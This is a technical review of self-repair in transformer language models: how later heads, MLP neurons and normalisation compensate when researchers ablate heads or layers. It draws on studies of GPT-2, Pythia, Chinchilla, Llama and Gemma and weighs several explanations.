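For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of head 2's output. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted head 2's output from the values that these six heads read, leaving everything else the same. The ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The six heads therefore erase the output because they read it, which is the case f = −x in the toy model, and they would have nothing to erase if head 2 were missing.

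Elhage and colleagues had suggested that such behaviour clears information that later layers no longer need. This would make room for more in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons and head outputs.

Erasure can also make a direct effect misleading. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head's direct effect favours "bottom" over "top", but it does so even when the head's input is unrelated text, so the apparent preference can't reflect anything in the sentence. On ordinary text, the six erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's direct effect on the choice between the two most likely tokens.

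This is strong evidence that erasure happens, but it concerns a single head in a very small model, and attention heads do the erasing. The evidence for MLP layers is more correlational. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts about capital cities. They fitted each MLP layer's output as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads in the same layer, plus the incoming residual stream and a constant. A negative weight means the MLP layer tends to write in the opposite direction to that head's output.

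In layer 9, ten of the twelve heads had negative weights, the lowest being −0.64. Head 9.8, which carries the name of the country to the final token, had a weight of 0.08. The MLP layer therefore seems to weaken most of the other heads' outputs and leave the useful one largely intact. Such erasure would make the relevant information stand out, rather than just reduce the model's confidence. However, a regression can't establish that the MLP layer responds to these heads, and Lv and colleagues did not test whether it would erase less if one of them were missing.

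Lv and colleagues also found that the final layer lowers the score of the correct answer in GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B. Its attention heads promote frequent tokens, and its MLP layer moves the prediction towards an average over the training text. They interpret this as protection against overconfidence. Late layers therefore lower the score of a likely answer in models other than Chinchilla too, but this result doesn't show that they lower it less after an ablation.

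### Neighbouring layers that correct each other

Patrawala and colleagues found a broader kind of erasure that occurs without any ablation. In some model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers partly reverse each other. For about 100,000 tokens of text, they compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In these families, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two layers write vectors of equal length, this means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

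The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, and training produces it. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern after 5% of its training but had begun to show one by 21%. MLP layers seem to do most of the correcting. Their outputs oppose those of earlier attention and MLP layers, whereas attention layers' outputs tend to agree with one another.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous one by varying how much of the previous layer's output it received, from none to double the normal amount. As that amount increased, the layer's own output opposed the previous layer's more strongly, in an almost linear relationship, and could erase it. When the same layer received none, its output often pointed in the same direction as the missing output and could partly replace it. This alignment was strongest in early layers.

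This looks more like the gradual function f = u − x than a switch. But the measure is the angle between two vectors, so it doesn't show how much of the missing output the next layer supplies. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that removing a layer's output entirely puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the replacement may be unrelated to the normal correction.

The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions. For pairs of layers with strong correction, the main directions in the first layer's output fell into two groups. The next layer cancelled directions in one group by writing an equal and opposite amount, which is again f = −x, and amplified those in the other by about half. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that each layer writes several possible interpretations of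 a token and the next layer, which has more context, removes those that don't fit. In "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" before the next layer removes the wrong ones.

These results suggest that erasure is an ordinary part of how many models work. But they don't confirm the Chinchilla results in newer models, because they concern the whole vector rather than the logit of the likely token. A layer can oppose the one before it in directions that don't affect that logit. The erasure also occurs at different depths, since the erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla are mostly late. Correction between neighbouring layers can't be necessary for all self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it and still has backup heads.

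### Removing several layers, and other kinds of model

If one layer is a backup for another, removing both should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone. *Accordion* (2026) reports the opposite for neighbouring layers in a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token. Removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. In four such groups of neighbours, the joint damage was 15% to 33% of the sum. For groups of layers spaced four apart, it was 96% to 103%, so their effects roughly added up.

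This result could occur if neighbouring layers correct or build on each other, because removing one would give the others an input they aren't suited to. The layers' first passes remained in place throughout, so the experiment does not directly test the Hydra effect. It does show that the damage from removing one layer can depend heavily on whether its neighbours are still there.

Later layers might also resist any disturbance of a certain size, whatever the ablated layer was doing. McGrath and colleagues did not use a size-matched control to rule this out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses one for an image model, comparing the removal of a block with a change of the same size unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change, though this may not hold for language models.

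Compensation between layers also occurs in models that make predictions from tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers and measured performance after each later layer. Performance often dropped at first and then recovered, but in TabPFN 2.5 it typically did not recover from changes to early layers. In Chinchilla, early layers are also the ones where ablation does far more damage than the layer's direct effect.

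## Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on short factual prompts, and most of what researchers know about backup heads comes from the IOI task. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and also found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, mainly for heads in later layers. On average, self-repair makes up for only part of what the head contributed. It also varies so much between tokens that removing a helpful head sometimes raises the logit of the correct token.

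"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" traces some of the repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream whatever the other components do. It traces another part to individual MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output.

### Ablating one head at a time

The text came from The Pile, the large, varied dataset used to train the Pythia models. Rushing and Nanda used up to a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smallest GPT-2 models, and fewer for larger models such as Llama-7B. At each position, they recorded a head's direct effect on the logit of the token that actually came next. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) and measured the change in that token's logit. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect.

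Like McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda measured each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. This measure works on any text because it doesn't require a wrong answer for comparison.

A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. For example, a head that continues numbered lists has little effect in the middle of a conversation. Averaging over all tokens would mostly capture noise, so the analysis used only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, or 20,000 out of a million.

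These tokens show what happens when the head matters, but they are atypical in other respects. When one head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, so that token's logit tends to be high. A high logit increases the repair that comes from normalisation, as the formula below shows.

The method also provides little evidence about heads that affect the output through other heads, such as previous-token heads. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their findings may not apply to the repair of these indirect contributions.

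### Partial on average, erratic on single tokens

For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head contributed on average. Surprisingly, some of these heads were in the last layer. The attention heads and MLP in each layer of a Pythia model work in parallel on the same input, so the last layer's MLP does not receive its heads' output, and only the final normalisation can respond to their removal.

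On the selected 2% of tokens, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads in models of different sizes and families. The amount of repair differed between heads, even within one layer, and they conclude that no simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fits the results. Repair was generally incomplete, and removing a head usually left a small but noticeable loss.

Results for single tokens vary even more. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 were self-repaired on average, but both had some tokens with little repair and others where the repair exceeded the head's contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and the rest of the model restores 0.7, removing the head raises the logit by 0.2.

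Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relation between head 20.14's direct effect and the damage from removing it, even though its direct effects were sizeable. McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly weak relation for whole layers, but Rushing and Nanda had expected a cleaner result from removing a single head.

Some of the scatter may come from the ablation itself, because the replacement output has a direct effect close to zero on average but not on every token. Averaging over thousands of tokens removes most of this error, but it remains in plots of single tokens.

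### How normalisation restores part of a logit

Let r be the residual stream after the last layer, and let S be the normalisation factor (σ in earlier sections), which is proportional to the length of r. If w is the unembedding row of the correct token, its logit is

logit = (w · r) / S

Suppose a researcher ablates a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, which changes the stream by Δh. No other component responds, but the normalisation factor changes to S′. The new logit is

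new logit = (w · r) / S′ + (w · Δh) / S′

The first term is the old logit multiplied by S/S′. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old factor, is ΔDE = (w · Δh) / S, so the second term is ΔDE multiplied by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the ablation leaves the stream's length unchanged, the ratio S/S′ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE. If it shortens the stream, the ratio is above 1 and the model scales up everything that remains.

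For example, suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The residual stream is about 2% shorter, which restores the other 0.29 even though no head or neuron has changed its output.

The amount restored depends mainly on the logit, not on the head. With the same logit and ratio, heads with different direct effects give these results:

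| Direct effect removed | Change in logit | Restored by normalisation | Share of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.20 | 0.30 | 298% |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 2.0 | −1.74 | 0.26 | 13% |

In the first row, removing a helpful head raises the logit, so overshoot can occur even when nothing downstream reacts. The last column also shows why percentages are unreliable for small direct effects, which is another reason to focus on tokens where the head's direct effect is large.

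Rescaling multiplies the gap between any two logits by S/S′, whichever token is correct, apart from the change due to the missing head. At a ratio of 1.02, a correct token that leads another by 10 logits gains a further 0.2, while one that trails by 10 falls a further 0.2 behind. Rushing and Nanda note that a head's direct effect is often significant when it exceeds 1, so 0.2 is not trivial.

### Why ablation usually shortens the stream

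Split the stream into the head's output h and everything else, q. Its squared length is

‖q + h‖² = ‖q‖² + 2 q · h + ‖h‖²

Zero ablation removes the terms 2 q · h and ‖h‖², so the stream gets shorter unless h points fairly strongly against the rest of the stream, q. Resample ablation replaces those terms with 2 q · h′ + ‖h′‖², where h′ is the replacement for h. If h and h′ are about equally long, the stream gets shorter only when h′ is less aligned with q than h was.

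This usually holds because a model's components often write in similar directions when they process the same text, and h′ comes from different text. On the selected 2% of tokens, the head strongly supports the correct token and other components probably do too, so the difference in alignment should be larger than usual. Mean ablation tends to fall between the other two methods because averaging cancels much of what varies from text to text, leaving a vector that is shorter than a typical output but not zero.

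Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the head's top 2% of tokens, the ratio was above 1 in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Zero ablation can also cause a larger distortion. Ablating a single head in the last layer of Pythia-160M can reduce the norm of the residual stream by around 5%. In the worked example, that would turn the drop of 0.21 into a gain of about 0.26. Rushing and Nanda observed such gains in this model, where zero-ablating a last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

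The difference between methods varies by head. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the normalisation factor by similar amounts for one head, but for another, zero ablation changed it much more than the other two did.

### How much of the repair is due to normalisation

When researchers ablate a head in an earlier layer, later heads and MLP layers can also respond. Rushing and Nanda therefore added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. They divided the part attributed to normalisation by the ablated head's direct effect on the same token, clipped the ratio to between 0% and 100%, and took the average. This average was around 30% in many layers of most of the models.

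Without these limits, a few tokens with extreme percentages dominated the average, but the limits make the figure ambiguous. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the others. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

They also sometimes describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the model restores 0.3, of which normalisation supplies 0.15. Normalisation has then restored 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

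Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured a closely related quantity in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the residual stream after the last layer, so no other component could respond, and recomputed the normalisation. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the usual direct effect, which assumes a fixed normalisation factor. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

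They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm's rescaling. In that model the discrepancy was zero, as expected. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.07 higher than that of a model fine-tuned with normalisation for the same number of steps.

The 49% includes discrepancies in both directions, so it is not a direct estimate of repair. If all of it were repair, the usual direct effect would be 1.49 times the recomputed one, and normalisation would restore about a third of the usual effect. That is close to Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but Baroni and colleagues removed outputs entirely and did not select tokens on which the head matters most.

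Some estimates from narrower tasks are much lower, but each is a share of something different.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Part due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head, on ordinary text | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gupta and colleagues | Several name-retrieving heads, on IOI | About 1% to 15% of the direct effect removed |
| Ahmad and colleagues | The true-or-false signal of one or two neurons | At most 4.5% of a later neuron's response |
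| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers, on IOI | About 20% of the growth in the backups' effects |

Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation, which tends to shorten the residual stream most. But they measured the difference between two names' logits, which was only about 4 to 5 in the intact Pythia models. Scaling by 1.02 adds 0.08 to a logit difference of 4 and 0.30 to a logit of 15. In their six Pythia models, normalisation restored 0.009 to 0.120 logits after ablation removed about 0.8. In GPT-2 XL, it restored at most 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the loss once they had ablated more than about 140 heads.

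Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's signal with the signal for the opposite answer, sometimes at several times its normal strength, rather than deleting it. This removes one vector from the residual stream but adds another, so the stream need not get shorter. In Gemma and Qwen, it grew longer as they increased the strength of the replacement signal on true statements.

They also asked how much of the change in a later neuron's contribution is due to rescaling. One Gemma neuron normally contributes −0.72 to the model's preference for the right verdict on false statements. When they swapped the earlier signal, the final normalisation factor shrank enough to multiply this contribution by 1.08, which alone would make it −0.78. Instead, it rose to about +0.61. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a contribution's sign, so the neuron's response must have another cause.

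This check by Ahmad and colleagues covered one featured neuron in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. In half of the 12 cases they report, rescaling would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction. The 4.5% is the largest share in the other half, and it comes from a dose well outside the neurons' normal range. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deleting a component shortens the stream and that normalisation then causes real repair, so their result does not contradict the 30%.

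Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors throughout GPT-2 small at their values in the intact model, then removed the name movers. The eight known backup heads kept 81% of the growth in their conditional co-ablation scores. The average growth for the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, which made the backups stand out more.

The missing 19% shows that the backups respond mainly to something other than the rescaling of their inputs. It is not a share of the restored logit difference, because the scores depend on squared changes in the logits. Normalisation can make up for a good part of a head's contribution when the correct token has a high logit, but it does not explain why the contributions of backup heads or opposing neurons change.

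### Neurons that cancel less

After an ablation, the late MLP layers in Chinchilla lower the likely answer's logit by less than they normally do. Rushing and Nanda searched smaller models for the neurons responsible for this kind of repair. Each neuron writes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so researchers can calculate its direct effect the same way as a head's.

Suppose a head adds x to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head's output subtracts 0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. If a researcher zeroes the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, and the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Self-repair is therefore 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and it also occurs in copy suppression heads.

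This happens only if the neuron depends on the head. If both respond separately to something earlier in the model, the neuron still subtracts 0.7x when the head is ablated, and the logit falls by the full x. A neuron that opposes the correct token in the intact model is therefore only a candidate until researchers ablate the head and check whether the opposition weakens.

Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, whose output the final MLP layer reads. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, then found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. On many of these tokens, the neuron had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation.

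The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, often strongly, so a layer can contain neurons that erase even when its total contribution is positive. Rushing and Nanda selected both the tokens and the neurons for large repair, so this experiment shows how the repair works when it is large, but not how often it occurs.

They next chose one head with a large average direct effect in each of four models, and studied it on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, at least one neuron in the final MLP layer made up for 10% or more of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. That layer has 11,008 neurons, so each would restore less than 0.01% if they shared a complete repair equally.

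A layer can restore little even when its top neuron contributes a lot. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons barely change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel. For example, if a few neurons restore 0.4 logits and thousands of others together remove 0.3, the layer restores only 0.1. In practice, Rushing and Nanda informally observed that the repair from a few top neurons was often about equal to the vast majority of the layer's total repair.

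Anti-erasure also accounts for less of the repair in Llama-7B than the 40% figure might suggest. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the neurons that contributed most to the repair usually opposed the correct token before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron usually did. The other high-ranking neurons must usually repair in another way, for example by adding more support to a token they did not previously oppose.

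### Different neurons on different prompts

The neuron that repairs the most varies from token to token. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens.

The neurons may still be somewhat specialised. If the ten neurons were chosen at random from the layer's 3,072, any given neuron would appear on about 0.3% of tokens. At least one neuron appears far more often than that, but no fixed group repairs the head on most text. Rushing and Nanda also noticed, without measuring it systematically, that the same neurons often repaired the head repeatedly within one prompt.

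They suggest these may be suppression neurons, which lower the probabilities of particular groups of related tokens. If so, the neurons that respond to an ablation would depend on which token the head was supporting. That token changes constantly on ordinary text, so the neurons would change too.

The results from Ahmad and colleagues fit this explanation, because their models always choose between the same two verdicts. On that task, the same neurons responded reliably across several hundred pairs of statements. One of them, in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, writes in directions related to the word "wrong". A neuron like this could matter a lot for true-or-false questions yet rarely appear among the top ten on web text.

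Erasure varies with the token even in an intact model. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many pairs of neighbouring layers clearly opposed each other at each token in text that Llama 3.1 8B had written. The average was 12.4 pairs at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". They compared whole vectors, not contributions to the correct logit, so the counts do not show how much repair to expect at each token. But if an intact model erases different amounts at different tokens, anti-erasure can probably restore different amounts too.

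## Why self-repair happens

A language model in normal use never loses a head or a layer, so it isn't obvious why training would prepare it for such a loss. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect surprising because parameters that only help after an ablation seem wasted. Either the behaviour is useful in some other way, or ablations make something ordinary look like repair. The second explanation clearly applies to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream whatever caused the change. It is harder to explain why heads and neurons change their own outputs.

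### Dropout and "natural dropout"

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, because a network that keeps losing random parts during training should learn not to depend on any one of them. If so, models trained without dropout shouldn't repair themselves. But the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model does, and it was trained without any form of dropout, including the kinds that skip whole layers.

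This shows that self-repair can occur without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have given GPT-2 more or stronger backup heads than it would otherwise have. Testing that would require two models that differ only in dropout, and neither group trained such a pair.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might have an effect similar to dropout. If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, a model that can compensate for the loss will perform better during training, even if the ability is useless afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. Tigges and colleagues found that heads in Pythia-160M sometimes abruptly stop performing their function during training while the model's performance stays about the same. This is consistent with the idea but doesn't show that such losses cause self-repair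 to develop.

Another suggested cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The suggestion doesn't include an explanation of how this would produce self-repair, so it doesn't yet make a testable prediction.

### Repair as a side effect of the ablation

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a learned function of the model. They became more cautious after finding that normalisation caused part of the effect. An ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, and the model was never trained to respond sensibly to such states. They suspect that more cases of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of this kind.

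Much of the repair persists under milder interventions, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. The damage was still artificial, because the rounding was deliberately crude, but the heads remained active.

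### Iterative inference

A different explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, starts from the way a prediction builds up over many layers. Each layer treats the residual stream as a guess about the next token and tries to reduce the error in it. Self-repair would then work as follows:

1. An early component writes a signal that a job needs doing, such as copying a name.
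2. The first later head able to do the job does it, and probably also writes a signal that the job is done.
3. Other heads that could have done the job read this second signal and stay inactive.
4. If researchers ablate the first head, the job remains unfinished, and one of the others does it.

No head has to be reserved for emergencies. The backups are ordinary heads that the earlier ones usually pre-empt.

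If heads write such a "done" signal, some should also respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda tested this by recording a head's output, adding it to the stream that the same head reads, and running the model again. When they added one, three and five times the original output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the head's direct effect fell in proportion.

Three observations weaken this result as evidence for the hypothesis. Some heads instead contribute more when they read their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Where the contribution falls, it falls in proportion to the amount added, which looks more like a gradual response than a signal that a job is finished. Adding a large vector to the residual stream also makes normalisation shrink everything else the head reads, which could explain some of the fall.

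The hypothesis also predicts that backup heads can do the main heads' job in an intact model. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text, though they don't say how often. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names, so the cue for the job is already present before the name movers act. But as they note, this is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between, including the name movers. The test is therefore a larger version of the ablation that first revealed the backups, and it adds less evidence than an independent test would.

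The third step, in which the backups read a "done" signal, has less support. Gupta and colleagues removed the output of the name-retrieving heads from what the selected backup heads read, but not from the rest of the model. If the backups were reading a "done" signal directly from those heads, this should have activated them. In the Pythia models, the backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, although it rose when the name-retrieving heads were removed altogether. The backups therefore seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the model. The copy suppression heads did respond to this narrower removal, suppressing the right name less.

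Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that some jobs are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and that others, such as S-inhibition in IOI, are too complicated for several layers to attempt in turn. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, because it doesn't specify in advance which jobs are iterative. The observation is also uncertain, because their usual measure covers only direct effects, and a previous-token head acts mainly through other heads.

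### Repair as a fixed response

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components respond to an important signal in the same way whether or not anyone has interfered with it. Some of these components counteract the signal, and they do so less when an ablation weakens it. This looks like repair to an observer who sees the model only before and after the ablation, but under this explanation no component needs to detect a loss or take over a function.

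The test used instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "baseball" replaced by another sport. For each model, the researchers kept the 478 to 598 pairs in which it judged both statements correctly.

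In each model, replacing the signal from one or two neurons with their signal from the partner statement removes 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. The experiment varies the signal from these "core" neurons while measuring what later components do.

The strength of the signal is the dose λ from the first section. A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. To measure a later component's contribution, E, the researchers replace its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, after changing that statement's core signal by the same rule. E is the resulting drop in preference for the right answer, so it is positive if the component supports that answer and negative if it opposes it. Unlike the direct effect, E includes the component's effects through later layers.

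The proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

At a dose of 0, the component gets no information from the core about which answer is right, so "own" is the component's contribution from other information. The slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*, because it passes the signal on.

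Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. In the intact model, the component contributes 1 − 2 = −1, so it counts against the right answer. With the signal removed it contributes 1, and with the signal inverted it contributes 1 + 2 = 3. A researcher who compared only the first two values might conclude that the component had changed its behaviour to compensate for the missing signal, but the same rule produces all three values.

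A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, whose output relates to the word "wrong", pushes against whichever answer the core supports. Its fitted contribution is −0.85 logits in the intact model, −0.20 with the signal removed and 0.46 with the signal inverted. Inverting the signal makes the core support the wrong answer, so the neuron then favours the right one.

### How well a straight line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of the core, mostly single neurons. They fitted a line for each component across three doses (1, 0 and −1), using the same slope for true and false statements but a separate value of "own" for each. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

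The figure of 68 counts components that clearly respond to the core, regardless of how linear the response is. Better evidence for linearity comes from two doses, ½ and −½, that the researchers measured after fitting the lines. The lines missed these measurements by a median of 9% of each component's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

Components that fit the line well are unlikely to switch sharply, because one that stayed at its resting level until the signal was nearly gone would be far off the line at a dose of ½.

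The line's fit at the extra doses doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear, because those doses lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would do reasonably well. Joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The curvature is real but small, and allowing for it changes the slopes by less than their margin of error. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

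Two results suggest that the slopes are properties of the trained models rather than of the procedure. The strongest counterweights respond similarly in versions of the models without instruction tuning. Components whose input weights align more closely with the core's output also tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, this alignment predicts a component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts steepness, and it doesn't predict the slope's sign.

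### The law in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues compiled the list of true-or-false components themselves, so they also tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which other researchers had already mapped. Here the core is the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner prompt swaps the two names. Ten of the heads they tested are in layers 10 and 11, so a change in the core can affect them.

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Four are documented backup heads (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9), one is the copy suppression head, 10.7, and one is the third name mover, 10.0. The seventh, 11.6, isn't on Wang and colleagues' list of backup heads, but Ahmad and colleagues label it one. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope. The other two documented backup heads among the ten, 10.1 and 10.6, show no measurable response.

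The remaining head, 11.10, at first had a curved response. It reads the core largely through head 10.7, which was also changing. Controlling 10.7 as well made the response of 11.10 nearly straight and almost quadrupled its slope, while the other heads' slopes changed little. The researchers added this control after seeing the exception, but the explanation is plausible because the control mainly affected 11.10.

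The count of seven depends somewhat on the method. With the reference values used in the true-or-false experiments, all ten heads have reliable slopes, though the lines predict new doses less well.

### Can a counterweight be a dormant backup?

Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so it need not oppose the answer in the intact model, although they often describe self-repair as the release of such opposition. Name mover 10.0, for example, supports the right name in the intact model but is a counterweight because it supports the name more when the other two name movers' signal weakens.

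The same negative slope can therefore describe components that seem quite different:

| Example | own | γ | Intact | Signal removed | Signal inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Opponent that becomes a helper | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dormant backup | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Helper that does more | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first and third rows correspond to two functions from the section on Chinchilla, erasure (f = −x) and the gradual form of the Hydra effect (f = u − x). The functions have the same slope, −1, and differ only in u, which is what the component contributes from other information.

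Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral is one real example of the third row. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model (0.002 logits by the fitted line), but 0.095 logits with the core's signal removed. Ablating it in the intact model would make it look irrelevant, and the same problem applies to the documented backups in GPT-2 small.

Most of the counterweights in the true-or-false experiments are of a different kind, however. Sorting all 52 by their fitted lines gives:

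| In the intact model | With the signal removed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the right answer | Opposes it less | 33 |
| Opposes the right answer | Supports it | 8 |
| Supports the right answer | Supports it more | 11 |

The eight in the middle row are all in Llama, and their effects are tiny. For nearly two thirds of the counterweights, removing the core's signal only makes them oppose the right answer less, as in anti-erasure. Many of these support the right answer only when the signal is inverted, and an ordinary ablation seldom inverts it on average.

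The law can therefore accommodate dormant backups, but "release" describes them poorly, because a component that contributes nothing in the intact model has no opposition to release. The law describes how a backup's contribution varies, but it doesn't explain where outside the core the backup gets the right answer or what normally holds it back. Iterative inference suggests that the backup reads the same cue as the main head and is normally inactive because the main head's work makes the backup's unnecessary.

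A backup component would contradict the law if it didn't respond to small changes in the core and became active only after a large loss, because its slope near the intact state would be zero. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and accept that their results don't rule it out elsewhere.

### How much the law explains

Part of the finding follows from the definitions. If a component contributes more after the signal is removed, its average slope between those two doses must be negative, so calling the compensating heads counterweights adds little. The substantial claims are that the response is gradual, is nearly proportional to the change in the signal, and occurs within the range of values the core takes on real prompts. These claims are well supported in the cases tested.

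Those cases are narrow because, apart from IOI, the evidence comes from one true-or-false task measured at a single token. The researchers chose components whose output weights favour or suppress recognisable words for truth and falsity, such as "lie" or "genuine". They chose them before changing any doses, so they didn't select the components that responded best. But the selection could easily affect the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays, and components without recognisable vocabulary may behave differently.

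Individual counterweights also vary a lot in importance. When the core's signal was inverted, the "wrong" neuron in Gemma made up for 17% of the lost preference on true statements and 25% on false ones. The featured neuron in Llama contributed less than 2% of the preference that remained.

Rushing and Nanda found that repair on ordinary text varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues reply that each ablation changes the signal by a different, uncontrolled amount, so repair would vary even if its slope relative to that amount were fixed. This could explain some of the variation, but they didn't test it on ordinary text, where the important signal changes from token to token and has no natural opposite. The fixed response also can't be the only mechanism, because normalisation causes some of the repair.

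### Why would training produce negative slopes?

Ahmad and colleagues don't explain why a model would learn to counteract its own correct signals. McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy suppression reduces overconfidence. Gupta and colleagues propose a related idea, that suppression corrects an overshoot earlier in the model.

Researchers used the logit lens to follow the preference for the right name through the layers of six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the preference rose above its final value and then fell back to it. In the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, it was highest at the output. Suppression is also weaker at larger scale. Copy suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the right name's lead in the 410-million-parameter model, or 25% of the final value, but only 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12-billion-parameter model. A small model may form a crude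 early prediction that later heads have to scale back, whereas a large one may need less correction. This would explain why later heads respond negatively to earlier ones, and it fits the idea that layers gradually improve a prediction.

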